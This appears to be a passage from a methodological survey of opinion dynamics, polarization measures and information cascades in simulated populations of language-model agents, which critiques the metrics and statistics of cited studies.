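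The default usually had a larger estimated effect than interaction. For GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable of the six models, interaction had a somewhat larger estimated effect, partly because the default had so little. Agents using either model changed their opinions very little, and the distance between the Grok agents' opinions stayed about the same throughout.

The populations that Probine and colleagues studied show how far convergence could go with almost no social influence. For Llama 3.1 agents discussing gun control, the fitted model gave a weight of 0.004 to neighbours, 0.669 to the agent's own current opinion, 0.038 to its starting opinion and 0.289 to the shared default. If agents with these weights ignored their neighbours entirely, the gap between any two would eventually shrink to

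$$\frac{0.038}{1-0.669}\approx 0.12$$

of its original size. That calculation leaves out random variation between messages, but it predicts a nearly uniform population without anyone persuading anyone else.

Neighbours mattered more in other cases. For Gemma 3 on gun control, neighbours had a weight of 0.16 and the default had a weight of 0.17. For Qwen 3 on vaccines, the weights were 0.17 and 0.22. Still, models with no neighbour term made the best predictions for several combinations of language model and topic.

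### Coupling gain

A more direct method is to change what a neighbour says and see how the agent responds. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, varied the neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and recorded the agent's updated opinion each time. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's updated opinion against the neighbour's. It is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if the agent copies the neighbour's opinion completely.

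The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the neighbour's opinion rises from 20 to 80, the DeepSeek agent's answer rises by about 26 points and the Claude agent's by 9. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Replacing the neighbour with an impersonal number also made little difference, with a gain of 0.50 for DeepSeek compared with 0.47 for a neighbour in the same test. Yang therefore treats the gain as sensitivity to evidence in general, although it could also be sensitivity to any number in the prompt.

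To test whole groups, Yang started them from different average opinions and compared where they finished. If $m_0$ is a group's starting mean and $p$ is the model's default, the final mean should be

$$m^*=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p$$

A group with $\kappa = 0$ averages its members' opinions and so keeps its starting mean, while a group with $\kappa = 1$ ends at the default wherever it began. On debatable claims, such as the merits of remote work, the group mean stayed within about 1.5 points of its starting value for all four models tested. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the mean fell by 46 points for Claude and GPT-5.5 and by 18 for DeepSeek, but hardly at all for Gemini.

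A fall towards 0 could partly reflect the end of the scale, so Yang repeated the test with facts whose answers lie between its two ends, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71%). Qwen groups moved to about 71 whether their starting mean was 15 or 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting means.

Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues had combined two mechanisms, averaging on debatable claims and a return to the default on settled facts. This is a fair reason not to generalize from their result, but Yang tested newer models on different claims, and Chuang and colleagues' topics all had known answers. The distinction between the two mechanisms is also a matter of degree. Yang counts DeepSeek as averaging on whether vaccines are harmful, although its mean fell by 6.5 points, too much to be noise.

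The coupling gain predicted group behavior poorly. When six agents discussed a topic by writing out their arguments, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged to final spreads below 5 points, even though these models had the lowest gains. The DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed split, with spreads of 59 points or more. A single written argument moved a DeepSeek agent noticeably (a gain of 0.27), but a group of written opinions barely did (0.01).

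Across 16 models, those whose agents responded more strongly to a group's written opinions, as measured beforehand, tended to end with a smaller spread of opinions (correlation -0.70). The groups had only six to ten members and talked for a few rounds, but the results show that language-model agents do not always converge, and that the same model can converge when it exchanges numbers but stay divided when it exchanges arguments.

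Group size and network structure also affect convergence. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify a model's individual biases, create new ones or overturn them, depending on the number of agents. Those individual biases are therefore not enough to predict what a population of the model's copies will agree on. Cau, Failla and Rossetti varied how often agents were linked to others with the same opinion. Populations with many links between agents who disagreed converged more easily, while those with few could keep distinct opinions. This is compatible with Probine and colleagues' finding that like-mindedness hardly mattered, because they tested how much weight agents give to like-minded neighbours rather than who their neighbours are.

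### Whether convergence is a harm

Agreement among many people is useful evidence partly because each of them might have caught a mistake that the others missed. It loses much of that value if they all make the same mistakes. When the errors of $N$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$, the mean of their answers is only as reliable as the mean of

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Someone who takes their agreement for ten separate confirmations will be far too confident. This is the danger of a manufactured consensus, and a campaign need not be behind it, since copies of one model can agree because they share a default.

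A population that has lost its diversity may also find it hard to correct itself. Cisneros-Velarde found that two agents who already agreed did not change their minds, sometimes giving the agreement itself as the reason. Compromise also produced some odd results. In one experiment, Llama 3 agents began evenly divided between full, partial and no funding for "destructive bombs", and two thirds ended up supporting partial funding.

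However, people who learn from the same evidence ought to converge. Suppose two agents give a true claim credences of 0.2 and 0.8, and both then see evidence that is twenty times as likely if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, their credences rise to 0.83 and 0.99, and the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.15. Disagreement and error both fall, as with the accurate vaccination campaign. Keeping a false belief in circulation for the sake of variety would harm whoever holds it.

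But learning does not always reduce the spread, even when everyone interprets the evidence in the same way. If the same two agents had started at 0.01 and 0.2, the same evidence would have taken them to 0.17 and 0.83, widening the gap from 0.19 to 0.67. With enough further evidence they would converge, but a researcher who stopped the run at this point would find that agreement had fallen, even though the agents were learning correctly.

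The learning defence is a rather weak account of how language-model agents reach agreement. Chuang and colleagues' agents moved towards the truth without receiving any evidence, and Cau and Pansanella found that logical fallacies helped to change agents' opinions. Akbar and colleagues cite work in which language models departed from Bayesian norms when given conflicting evidence. Groups of people also tend to keep more of their disagreements, so agreement in a simulation may be weak evidence of how the same discussion would affect people.

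One could reply that the model learned its default from far more text than a few simulated neighbours could supply. Yang's water example supports this: the Qwen groups that returned to their default reached the right answer whether they started above or below it, while the DeepSeek groups that averaged faithfully agreed on whatever wrong number they had started near. Knowing whether a consensus came from social influence or from the model's default therefore doesn't establish whether it is accurate.

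Researchers can avoid taking a side in this dispute by reporting how much opinions differ separately from how accurate they are. *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics* (Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou, 2026) does this in a numerical model of two hostile groups and a possibly biased media outlet. It examines when better information or censorship makes average opinion more accurate and reduces disagreement, and when it backfires. When a claim has a known answer, accuracy indicates whether the agents were right to converge. The Ship of Theseus puzzle has no known answer to check against. The populations that discussed it agreed with either statement, so their consensus is not evidence for one view over the other. The case for counting the lost diversity as a harm is therefore stronger there.

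## Polarization

Polarization is the division of a population into opposed positions. Simulations usually measure it by the variance of stances, but researchers also use this statistic to measure diversity. Chuang and colleagues call its square root, the standard deviation, "diversity", and Nasim and Fay call the variance both "polarization" and "diversity". If lower diversity and higher polarization both count as harms, a critic can fault a campaign whether the variance falls or rises.

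In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) argue that the word "polarization" covers many concepts. They distinguish nine phenomena that might count as polarization, suggest a measure for each, and examine which of these phenomena the three main families of computational models produce. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (2013), an earlier paper by the same group, treats both polarization and diversity as descriptions of how attitudes vary across a population.

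Studies of agent populations often run together five things:

- spread, or how far apart the agents' stances are overall
- the existence of two camps with few agents in between
- the distance between groups, such as network communities or age groups
- agreement within each group
- sorting along network ties, which means that agents mostly have links to others who share their stance

### Spread and camps

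Variance measures spread. It equals half the average squared difference between two agents drawn at random, where a draw may pick the same agent twice:

$$V=\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

In outcome B of the ten-agent example, five agents are at -1 and five are at 0.6, so the variance is 0.64, compared with 0.04 without a campaign.

Variance does not show whether a population has split into camps. The example's starting population is spread evenly from -0.8 to 0.8 and has a variance of 0.32. A population with five agents at -0.57 and five at 0.57 has almost the same variance but no agents in the middle.

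The bimodality coefficient can tell these two populations apart. If $z_i=(x_i-\bar x)/\sqrt{V}$ is an agent's distance from the mean in standard deviations, the coefficient is

$$b=\frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^3\right)^2+1}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^4}$$

An even spread over an interval scores 0.56, and higher values suggest two camps. The starting population scores 0.59, and the two camps at ±0.57 score 1, the maximum.

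The coefficient is 1 for any population with exactly two stances, however close those stances are. The population without a campaign, with five agents at -0.4 and five at 0, scores as high as outcome B, and so does a population with nine agents at 0.1 and one at 0.2. The coefficient is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the distance between stances.

### Division across a network

Neither measure takes account of who reads whom. Disagreement across the network's links does. If $E$ is the set of links and $|E|$ is their number, the average squared disagreement is

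$$D=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

Suppose the ten agents form two communities of five. Each agent is linked to every other member of its own community and to one agent in the other community, which makes 25 links. If outcome B's camps coincide with the communities, only the five links between communities connect opponents, and $D$ is 0.51. If instead one community has three agents at -1 and two at 0.6, while the other has two at -1 and three at 0.6, at least 13 links connect opponents, so $D$ is at least 1.33.

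Disagreement across links is therefore lower in the network where opponents seldom meet. A researcher who read a fall in $D$ as reconciliation could be looking at segregation. To avoid this mistake, $D$ can be compared with $2V$, the average squared difference between agents drawn at random. Assortativity, the correlation between the stances at the two ends of a link, makes this comparison. When all agents have the same number of links, it equals

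$$r=1-\frac{D}{2V}$$

The variance can also be divided exactly into two parts. If community $k$ has $n_k$ members, mean stance $\bar x_k$ and variance $V_k$, then

$$V=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}V_k}_{\text{within communities}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar x_k-\bar x)^2}_{\text{between communities}}$$

The table applies these measures to outcome B in both arrangements, with 13 links joining opponents in the mixed one.

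| Measure | Camps match communities | Camps mixed three and two |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Variance between communities | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Variance within communities | 0 | 0.61 |
| Distance between community means | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Disagreement across links | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| Assortativity | 0.60 | -0.04 |

A small between-community part of the variance is not evidence of sorting, because randomly dividing these ten agents into two groups of five would give 0.07 on average, more than the mixed arrangement has. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the groups. Grouping agents by whether they are above or below 0 would put all of outcome B's variance between groups, whatever the network looked like.

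Nasim and Fay applied the split to populations whose two communities started with different opinions. They report that by the end, nearly every campaign had removed a further 0.05 to 0.08 of the variance between communities, while the variance within them was almost the same as in runs without a campaign.

### Campaigns and the variance of stances

In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) had one language model write misinformation on topics such as the flat Earth and another write rebuttals. The rebutting model had a limited budget, which stronger messages used up faster. A judge model rated the strength of each message.

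Each of the population's 50 members was a number between -1 (against the conspiracy theory) and +1 (for it), which changed by a bounded-confidence rule. Twenty members started on the debunker's side, ten on the other side and twenty in between.

Qasmi and colleagues define polarization as variance. Over 100 rounds, it reached about 40%, 70% and 80% at confidence distances of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. They do not explain what these are percentages of. Variances of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 would fit their other results, since at a distance of 0.9 about 50% of the population sided with the debunker and 38% with the source of misinformation.

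The pattern is the reverse of what bounded confidence normally produces. Agents who listen to more distant opinions average over a wider range, so the population should come together. The update rule that Qasmi and colleagues print may explain the difference. If neighbours $n$ and $m$ have opinions less than $\mu$ apart, then

$$O_m\leftarrow O_m+\mu\,(O_m-O_n)$$

This moves $m$ away from $n$. With $\mu=0.3$, an agent at 0.4 whose neighbour is at 0.2 moves to 0.46. The usual rule has $O_n-O_m$ in the brackets and would move the agent to 0.34.

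If the simulation used the printed rule, a larger $\mu$ made more neighbours repel each other, and by larger steps. Polarization would then have risen with $\mu$ regardless of what the language models wrote. If the rule is a misprint, the result needs another explanation. Qasmi and colleagues also call $\mu$ confirmation bias, but only agents with a large $\mu$ take distant opinions into account.

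In another test at the largest distance, the debunker sent especially strong messages for the first 20 rounds, and its following peaked at 52%. Polarization rose sharply during those rounds and then gradually declined. Both campaigns were active in these simulations, so the results do not show how much the population would have divided without them.

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, compared the network under each attack with the same network left alone. Their agents read and wrote actual posts. At each step, the program picked one agent, favouring the more active ones, to write a post expressing its stance. The agents that received the post then revised their stances based on the post, their previous stance and a stubbornness value the program had assigned them.

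An adversary could take over two, four or six agents. It moved each agent's opinion to the extreme of the side the agent already favoured (-1 or +1) and made the agent more active and more stubborn. The attack could therefore amplify both sides of a debate about remote working or universal basic income. It did not promote any particular claim, and none of its content had to be false.

Averaged over ten runs, polarization rose faster and further as the number of manipulators grew. Spreading manipulators across communities increased polarization more than choosing them at random or picking the best-connected agents. Manipulators who never changed their minds had a much larger effect than those who could. When manipulators could change their minds, polarization often drifted back towards its level without an attack.

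Part of the increase may come from the manipulators' own stances, because the formula in Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' paper averages over all agents, including the manipulators. If 100 agents all have a stance of 0, moving three of them to -1 and three to +1 raises the variance from 0 to 0.06 before anyone has read a post, while moving one to each extreme raises it to 0.02. Leaving the manipulators out of the average would show how much they influenced everyone else.

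Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also measured what they call extremization, the average distance of stances from 0:

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i|$$

Extremization can detect changes that variance misses. In outcome A, extremization is 0.4, compared with 0.2 without a campaign, although the variance is 0.04 in both cases. But the measure counts confidence as extreme even when the evidence supports it. A population that fully accepts that vaccination has reduced child mortality would get the highest possible score.

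None of the countermeasures tested generally brought polarization back to its level without an attack. In one, some agents always opposed the prevailing opinion around them. These contrarians generally reduced polarization during an attack, but they could increase it when there was no attack.

Nasim and Fay found the opposite effect. On all eight of their claims, variance ended lower with a campaign than without one. Their campaign agents were outside the population, so they did not count towards its variance, and each sent the same argument to everyone it reached in a round. Nasim and Fay explain that the agents furthest from the argument moved most, which drew the population together. The manipulators in the other study could pull opposite sides outwards. Whether a campaign polarizes a population seems to depend largely on which agents it moves and in which direction.

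### Divided groups and changing ties

The groups that disagree can be demographic groups rather than network communities. Borah, Mihalcea and Perez-Rosas (2026), in *Persuasion at Play*, studied agents with demographic personas and found that accuracy in judging misinformation differed by up to 15 percentage points between groups. They also report that the agents formed echo chambers, in line with human patterns of group polarization. In social psychology, group polarization means that like-minded people become more extreme after discussing a subject. They may also come to agree more closely, so variance within the group can fall while group polarization increases.

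In a 2025 preprint, Borah and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had rural or urban, female or male, and young or old personas. Some groups shared a persona and others mixed opposite ones. The agents first judged whether a rumour was true. They then read arguments for and against it, tried to persuade one another for two rounds, and gave a final verdict. The outcome was the change in the share of correct judgements:

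$$\Delta CR=CR_{\text{final}}-CR_{\text{initial}}$$

Arguments written by language models increased accuracy, and arguments written by people reduced it. Groups with a shared persona gained less from the model-written arguments in four of the six demographics and lost more from the human-written ones in five. Borah and colleagues interpret this as an echo chamber. The evidence is fairly weak, since a fair coin comes up heads at least four times in six tosses about a third of the time.

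$\Delta CR$ measures accuracy, not polarization. Suppose two agents disagree about a rumour and then agree. $\Delta CR$ is +0.5 if they settle on the right answer and -0.5 if they settle on the wrong one, but the disagreement disappears either way. To test for group polarization, Borah and colleagues would need to record how strongly the agents held their views before and after the discussion.

Groups can also change because agents choose new contacts. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) let ties and opinions change together in three networks of about 1,000 users each. They built the networks from real posts about COVID-19 vaccines, the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. At each of 2,000 steps, a randomly chosen user read a few posts and wrote a new one. With a set probability, the user then stopped following one account and followed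 another, which kept the number of ties roughly constant. Gu and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

One of their main measures was modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected by chance. In the ten-agent network, 20 of the 25 links are inside communities and we would expect half by chance, so modularity is 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3. The formula does not include the agents' stances, so modularity would be 0.3 whether or not the camps matched the communities, and even if all ten agents agreed.

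High modularity isn't enough to show that a network has echo chambers, though Gu and colleagues treat it as a sign of them. In their simulation of the vaccine discussion, modularity averaged 0.56, which indicates clear communities, but assortativity was -0.27. If this is assortativity by opinion, as they define it, linked users agreed less often than chance would predict.

They also tested how the choice of accounts recommended to users affected the vaccine network. Modularity ended at 0.745 when users could choose among accounts whose posts resembled their own, 0.689 with random accounts and 0.679 with the most distant accounts in the network. For opinions, they used a measure called stance polarization:

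$$P=|p_{\text{for}}-p_{\text{against}}|$$

Here $p_{\text{for}}$ and $p_{\text{against}}$ are the shares of posts on each side. Despite its name, the measure is 0 when the population splits into two equal camps and 1 when everyone takes the same side. If it is computed over agents instead of posts, it is 0 for outcome B and 1 for outcome A.

Recommending friends of friends increased this measure most, and recommending distant accounts reduced it most. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first strategy risks deepening divisions and that the second can reduce them. Judging by the formula, however, friend-of-friend recommendations made one side more dominant, and distant ones made the two sides more equal. Measured by modularity, recommending similar accounts polarized the network most. Yet it produced somewhat lower stance polarization than random recommendations, although that reduction was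 unstable.

The choice of language model can determine whether a population divides. In a preliminary test with invented users, ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters over the COVID-19 vaccine, while Gemini agents tended to agree in favour of it. Gemini agents often wrote neutral or supportive posts even when instructed to oppose the vaccine, and a population cannot stay divided for long if no agent argues for one of the sides.

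### Polarization as a mark of disinformation

For claims that are true or false, a rise in polarization cannot identify disinformation. Variance, bimodality, disagreement across links and the other measures of polarization described here all stay the same if every agent's stance changes sign. A population that divided because half of it learned the truth therefore gets the same score as one that divided because half of it was deceived.

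Suppose that every agent accepts a false claim with a stance of 0.9, and that a correction moves agents to -0.9 one at a time. When a share $s$ of the population has changed its mind, the variance is

$$V=s(1-s)\times 1.8^2=3.24\,s(1-s)$$

The variance starts at 0, reaches 0.81 when half the agents have learned the truth, and returns to 0 when all of them have. A lie spreading the same way through a well-informed population would produce the same curve, so polarization peaks when a campaign has persuaded half the agents, whether or not the campaign is honest. A researcher who stopped the run at the peak would blame the correction for dividing the population, while one who waited until everyone believed the lie would find no polarization.

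Some of the simulations contain similar cases. In Qasmi and colleagues' game, variance rose sharply during the surge of debunking, although their update rule may have contributed. In the selective-sharing model, the propagandist could deceive policy makers by making their beliefs converge until they were nearly certain that the worse treatment was better.

News can also have much the same effect on a network whichever side it favours. Gu and colleagues exposed the vaccine network to a story about the vaccine's benefits in one simulation and a story about its dangers in another. Modularity, initially 0.56, fell by about 0.003 after the first story and 0.006 after the second. Average support for vaccination rose in both cases, apparently because the large pro-vaccine majority responded to the story about dangers by posting more in favour of the vaccine.

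One argument for keeping polarization in the definition is that some campaigns may try to set people against each other by encouraging both sides, rather than make them believe something. The attack in Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' study does this. On a question such as universal basic income, where much of the dispute is about values, stances may not be accurate or inaccurate, and the average stance can stay the same while the two sides move apart. A measure of polarization is then the natural way to detect the campaign's effect.

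This reply is a good reason to measure polarization, but a weaker reason to treat it as a sign of disinformation. Two honest advocacy groups, one for basic income and one against, could move the same agents by the same amounts as a disinformation campaign. The variance in stances would be identical, so telling the two cases apart would require knowing who was behind the messages and what they wanted. Stances also do not show whether the two camps have come to distrust or dislike each other, which may be the more serious harm, since people can disagree sharply about basic income and still get along.

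## Cascade size and reach

Researchers reconstruct cascades to measure how far a message travelled and through whom. A cascade is the tree of reshares and replies, or of belief changes, that starts from one source. Average belief, convergence and polarization describe only where a population's stances end up. A large cascade does not necessarily show that a campaign has worked, but it is easy to read it that way, partly because real platforms display shares but not beliefs.

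### Measuring a cascade

In a cascade of sharing, every point in the tree is a message, and a link joins each reshare or reply to the message it responds to. Five measures are common:

- Size is the number of messages in the tree, including the original.
- Depth is the number of links between the original and the message furthest from it.
- Breadth is the largest number of messages at the same distance from the original.
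- Reach is the number of different agents who see at least one of the messages.
- Structural virality is the average distance between two messages in the tree.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, introduced the last measure to distinguish a single large broadcast from content that passes from person to person over many generations. If $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between messages $i$ and $j$ in a tree of $n$ messages, structural virality is

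$$\nu=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}d_{ij}$$

The table compares two cascades of seven messages. In the star, six agents reshare the original directly. In the chain, each agent reshares the previous agent's message.

| Measure | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 | 7 |
| Depth | 1 | 6 |
| Breadth | 6 | 1 |
| Structural virality | 1.71 | 2.67 |

Of the star's 21 pairs of messages, six are one link apart and fifteen are two links apart, so the average distance is 36/21. The chain's distances add up to 56, so its average is 56/21. A star's structural virality stays below 2 at any size, while that of a chain of $n$ messages is $(n+1)/3$, which grows without limit. In data on a billion sharing events on Twitter, Goel and colleagues found that structural virality was usually low, whatever the size of the cascade.

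Reach depends on who follows whom as well as on the cascade tree. A post that nobody shares has a size of 1, but it reaches ten agents if its author has ten followers. A chain of seven messages reaches only seven agents if each author has one follower.

Twitter and several similar platforms credit every reshare to the original poster, so a chain of reshares looks like a star in the data. Researchers then have to infer the real tree, and according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. A simulation can avoid this problem by logging which copy of a post each agent reshared.

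### The branching rule

Suppose each message attracts $R$ new shares on average, whatever its place in the tree. The original then produces $R$ shares, these produce $R^2$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected size is

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

This gives an expected cascade size of 2 for $R=0.5$, 10 for $R=0.9$ and 20 for $R=0.95$. When $R$ is near 1, a small difference in how readily agents share can therefore double the average cascade size. If $R$ is 1 or more, the expected size has no limit, although in a simulation the number of agents limits it.

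*Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* examined 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook and found that branching processes could model their structure. The 2018 study also found that content spread more slowly when taking part required more effort, such as filming oneself instead of tapping a button. A simulation's designer may similarly influence $R$, the average number of new shares each share produces, by deciding what agents can do and how often they act.

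The rule also shows why averages over a few cascades are unstable. If the number of new shares per message follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the standard deviation of cascade size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{(1-R)^3}}$$

For $R=0.9$, the standard deviation of cascade size is 30, three times the average of 10. About 41% of these cascades consist of the original message alone, and more than half contain at most two messages. The average depends on a few very large cascades, which a small sample will probably miss or overrepresent. The average size of three cascades has a standard error of 17, and reducing that to 1 takes 900 cascades.

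Real cascades are similarly uneven. *Exploring the complex pattern of information spreading in online blog communities* reconstructed 880,195 cascades from one blogging site. Cascade sizes in that 2015 data set followed a power law, so very large cascades were rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. 63% of the posts were cited only once.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

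Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) reported that false news spread faster and deeper than true news among people. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, objected that such comparisons need to control for size, since larger cascades also tend to be deeper and broader. When they compared true and false news cascades of the same size, the differences in depth and breadth largely vanished. They conclude that the two kinds of news may spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are, which corresponds to $R$ in the branching rule.

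The Poisson case shows how this can happen. If message $i$ attracts $c_i$ shares, the probability of a particular tree, with each message's shares listed in order, is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-R}R^{c_i}}{c_i!}=e^{-Rn}R^{\,n-1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_i!}$$

The two factors that contain $R$ are the same for every tree of size $n$, so a seven-message chain is 720 times as likely as a seven-message star whether $R$ is 0.5 or 0.9. More infectious content produces larger cascades but does not change the mix of shapes at a given size.

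Cascade shape can still be informative. Juul and Ugander found that structural differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained after they controlled for size. But when a campaign's cascades become larger, deeper and broader together, the increases in depth and breadth may only reflect the increase in size.

### Two simulations of sharing

This problem affects the results of *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3. Ten were campaign operators who promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. Half of the other 40 agents shared the campaign's political views, and half held opposing views.

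In one setting, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they knew both and regularly discussed what to do. Each setting had three runs of 50 rounds. The table gives averages for the posts that operators started.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Depth | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
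| Breadth | 2.71 | 3.08 | 3.24 |
| Reshares per post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

A post with any response has a depth of at least 1, so an average depth of 0.53 means that at least 47% of posts received no response. The average number of responses per message in a set of cascades is one minus the reciprocal of the average cascade size. This number rose only from 0.74 to 0.78 between the first and last settings, while average cascade size rose by 19%.

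Orlando and colleagues report that size and breadth were significantly greater in the last two settings than in the first. With three runs per setting, the test they used cannot produce a p-value below 0.05 if each run counts as one observation, so they must have counted individual posts. Posts from the same run share agents and history, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The operators also enlarged their own cascades. With group discussion, the average post drew 3.56 responses, about 1.5 of them directly from ordinary agents. The rest came from other operators or from further down the cascade. Between 82% and 96% of operators' reshares were of other operators' posts, so measures of the campaign's effect on ordinary agents should count operators' messages separately. The audience did not become more diverse as the cascades grew, judging by how evenly responses were spread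 among ordinary agents.

Orlando and colleagues counted replies as part of a cascade whether they supported or attacked the original post. They caution that agents who used the campaign's hashtag did not necessarily endorse its aims. They did not measure what the agents believed, so the study shows that the campaign received more attention but not that it persuaded anyone.

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared the spread of true and false news without a campaign. Each simulation began with 50 agents and added up to two more at each of 40 steps. About 10% of the news posts were false. True news would get more total shares simply because there was more of it, so the table shows shares per post.

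| Model and condition | Shares per 100 true posts | Shares per 100 false posts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no fact-checking | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no fact-checking | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, no fact-checking | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, fact-checking by another model | 186 | 69 |

Without fact-checking, agents shared false posts less often than true ones, the reverse of the pattern reported for people. The evidence is thin because the three models together shared false posts only four times. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents avoid sharing uncertain claims and that safety training makes them even more cautious. In a separate test of individual reactions rather than cascades, they gave 204 agents the profiles of 204 survey participants. Both groups liked and commented on posts at similar rates, though the people shared slightly more.

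The last row of the table shows a problem with using shares to measure harm. Among GPT-4o agents, shares of false posts rose from 2 to 31 when another model checked posts without searching the web, and false posts rose from 2.3% to 4.0% of all shares. By both measures, fact-checking made things worse, yet Liu and colleagues conclude that it limited misinformation and increased engagement with accurate news. The agents may, however, have been commenting on or criticizing what they shared.

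### Direct and relayed persuasion

Belief cascades are harder to reconstruct than sharing cascades. If an agent changes its mind after reading three neighbours, the log does not show which one was responsible, or whether it took all three. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* therefore estimates the influence of each kind of exposure statistically. Its 4,400 runs combine four language models, five networks of 18 to 42 agents and 55 policy statements. Each run lasts ten rounds and has either one persuader or two on opposite sides.

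One outcome is the share of agents whose credence rises by at least 0.10. With a single persuader, this share was 69–83% in the four sparser networks and 22–52% in the densest. With two opposed persuaders, the order reversed, and 49–68% of agents in the densest network moved towards the first persuader, compared with 37–55% in the sparser networks.

This measure also needs a baseline run without persuaders, which the design does not include. If the agents in the ten-agent example keep their order from most sceptical to most accepting, credence rises by at least 0.10 for eight agents in outcome A and three in outcome B, but also for two without a campaign.

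To separate direct from relayed influence, the study counts how often each agent saw a persuader's own messages and how often it saw the same position in another agent's message. It then estimates the change in credence $\Delta b$ associated with one more exposure of each kind:

$$\Delta b=\alpha+\beta_{\text{direct}}\,x_{\text{direct}}+\beta_{\text{relay}}\,x_{\text{relay}}+\text{error}$$

With two persuaders, the equation has a separate pair of terms for each. Each additional direct exposure to the persuader opposing the statement was associated with a fall in credence of 0.004 to 0.007. The roughly 50 such exposures in a whole run add up to a fall of 0.22–0.32, compared with 0.015–0.053 for relayed exposures to the same position. Agents who were not instructed to persuade could thus extend a persuader's influence, though their effect was usually much smaller than that of the persuader's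 own messages.

With a single persuader, the estimated effects of both kinds of exposure were close to zero, and their signs varied between models, even though most agents in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader. Counting exposures would therefore not have identified the agents who changed their minds. The starting beliefs may partly explain the near-zero effects. The program gave agents closer to the persuader in the network a higher initial credence, so the agents likely to see the most messages may also have had the least room to move towards the persuader.

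### Ignition probability

The branching rule treats every exposure as a separate chance of success. This fits simple contagion, in which one contact can be enough. In complex contagion, a person adopts a belief or behaviour only after several contacts have done so. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) tested which pattern language-model agents follow.

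In one experiment, researchers told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that the model would answer "adopt" instead of "decline". The probability rose in an S-shaped curve as more peers accepted the forecast, which is characteristic of complex contagion. For a plausible forecast, agents running on a small Qwen model reached a probability of 0.5 when about 3 peers had accepted it if the peers were professional meteorologists, but only at 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours.

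The prompt probably helped produce this curve, because it described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. When Banerjee and Moghaddas described the agent as highly sceptical instead, it never adopted the claim, however many peers did.

They then placed 30 agents in a network and made 15% of them believers at the start. At each step, every undecided agent learned what proportion of its neighbours believed the forecast and adopted it with the measured probability. If $f_m$ is the proportion of believers at the end of run $m$, the ignition probability over $M$ runs is the share of runs in which more than half of the agents end up believing:

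$$P_{\text{ign}}=\frac{\text{number of runs with } f_m>0.5}{M}$$

If believing means having a positive stance, outcome A in the ten-agent example counts as ignition because all ten agents believe the claim, while outcome B does not because exactly half do. One more believer would make B count as ignition, so researchers should also report the final proportions.

Ignition probability dropped steeply as the forecast temperature became less plausible. Near the drop, runs with identical settings ended with either widespread belief or little belief. Average belief would be misleading here, because if half the runs end near 0 and half near 1, the average of 0.5 describes none of them. Each temperature had only 20 runs, so an estimated ignition probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11.

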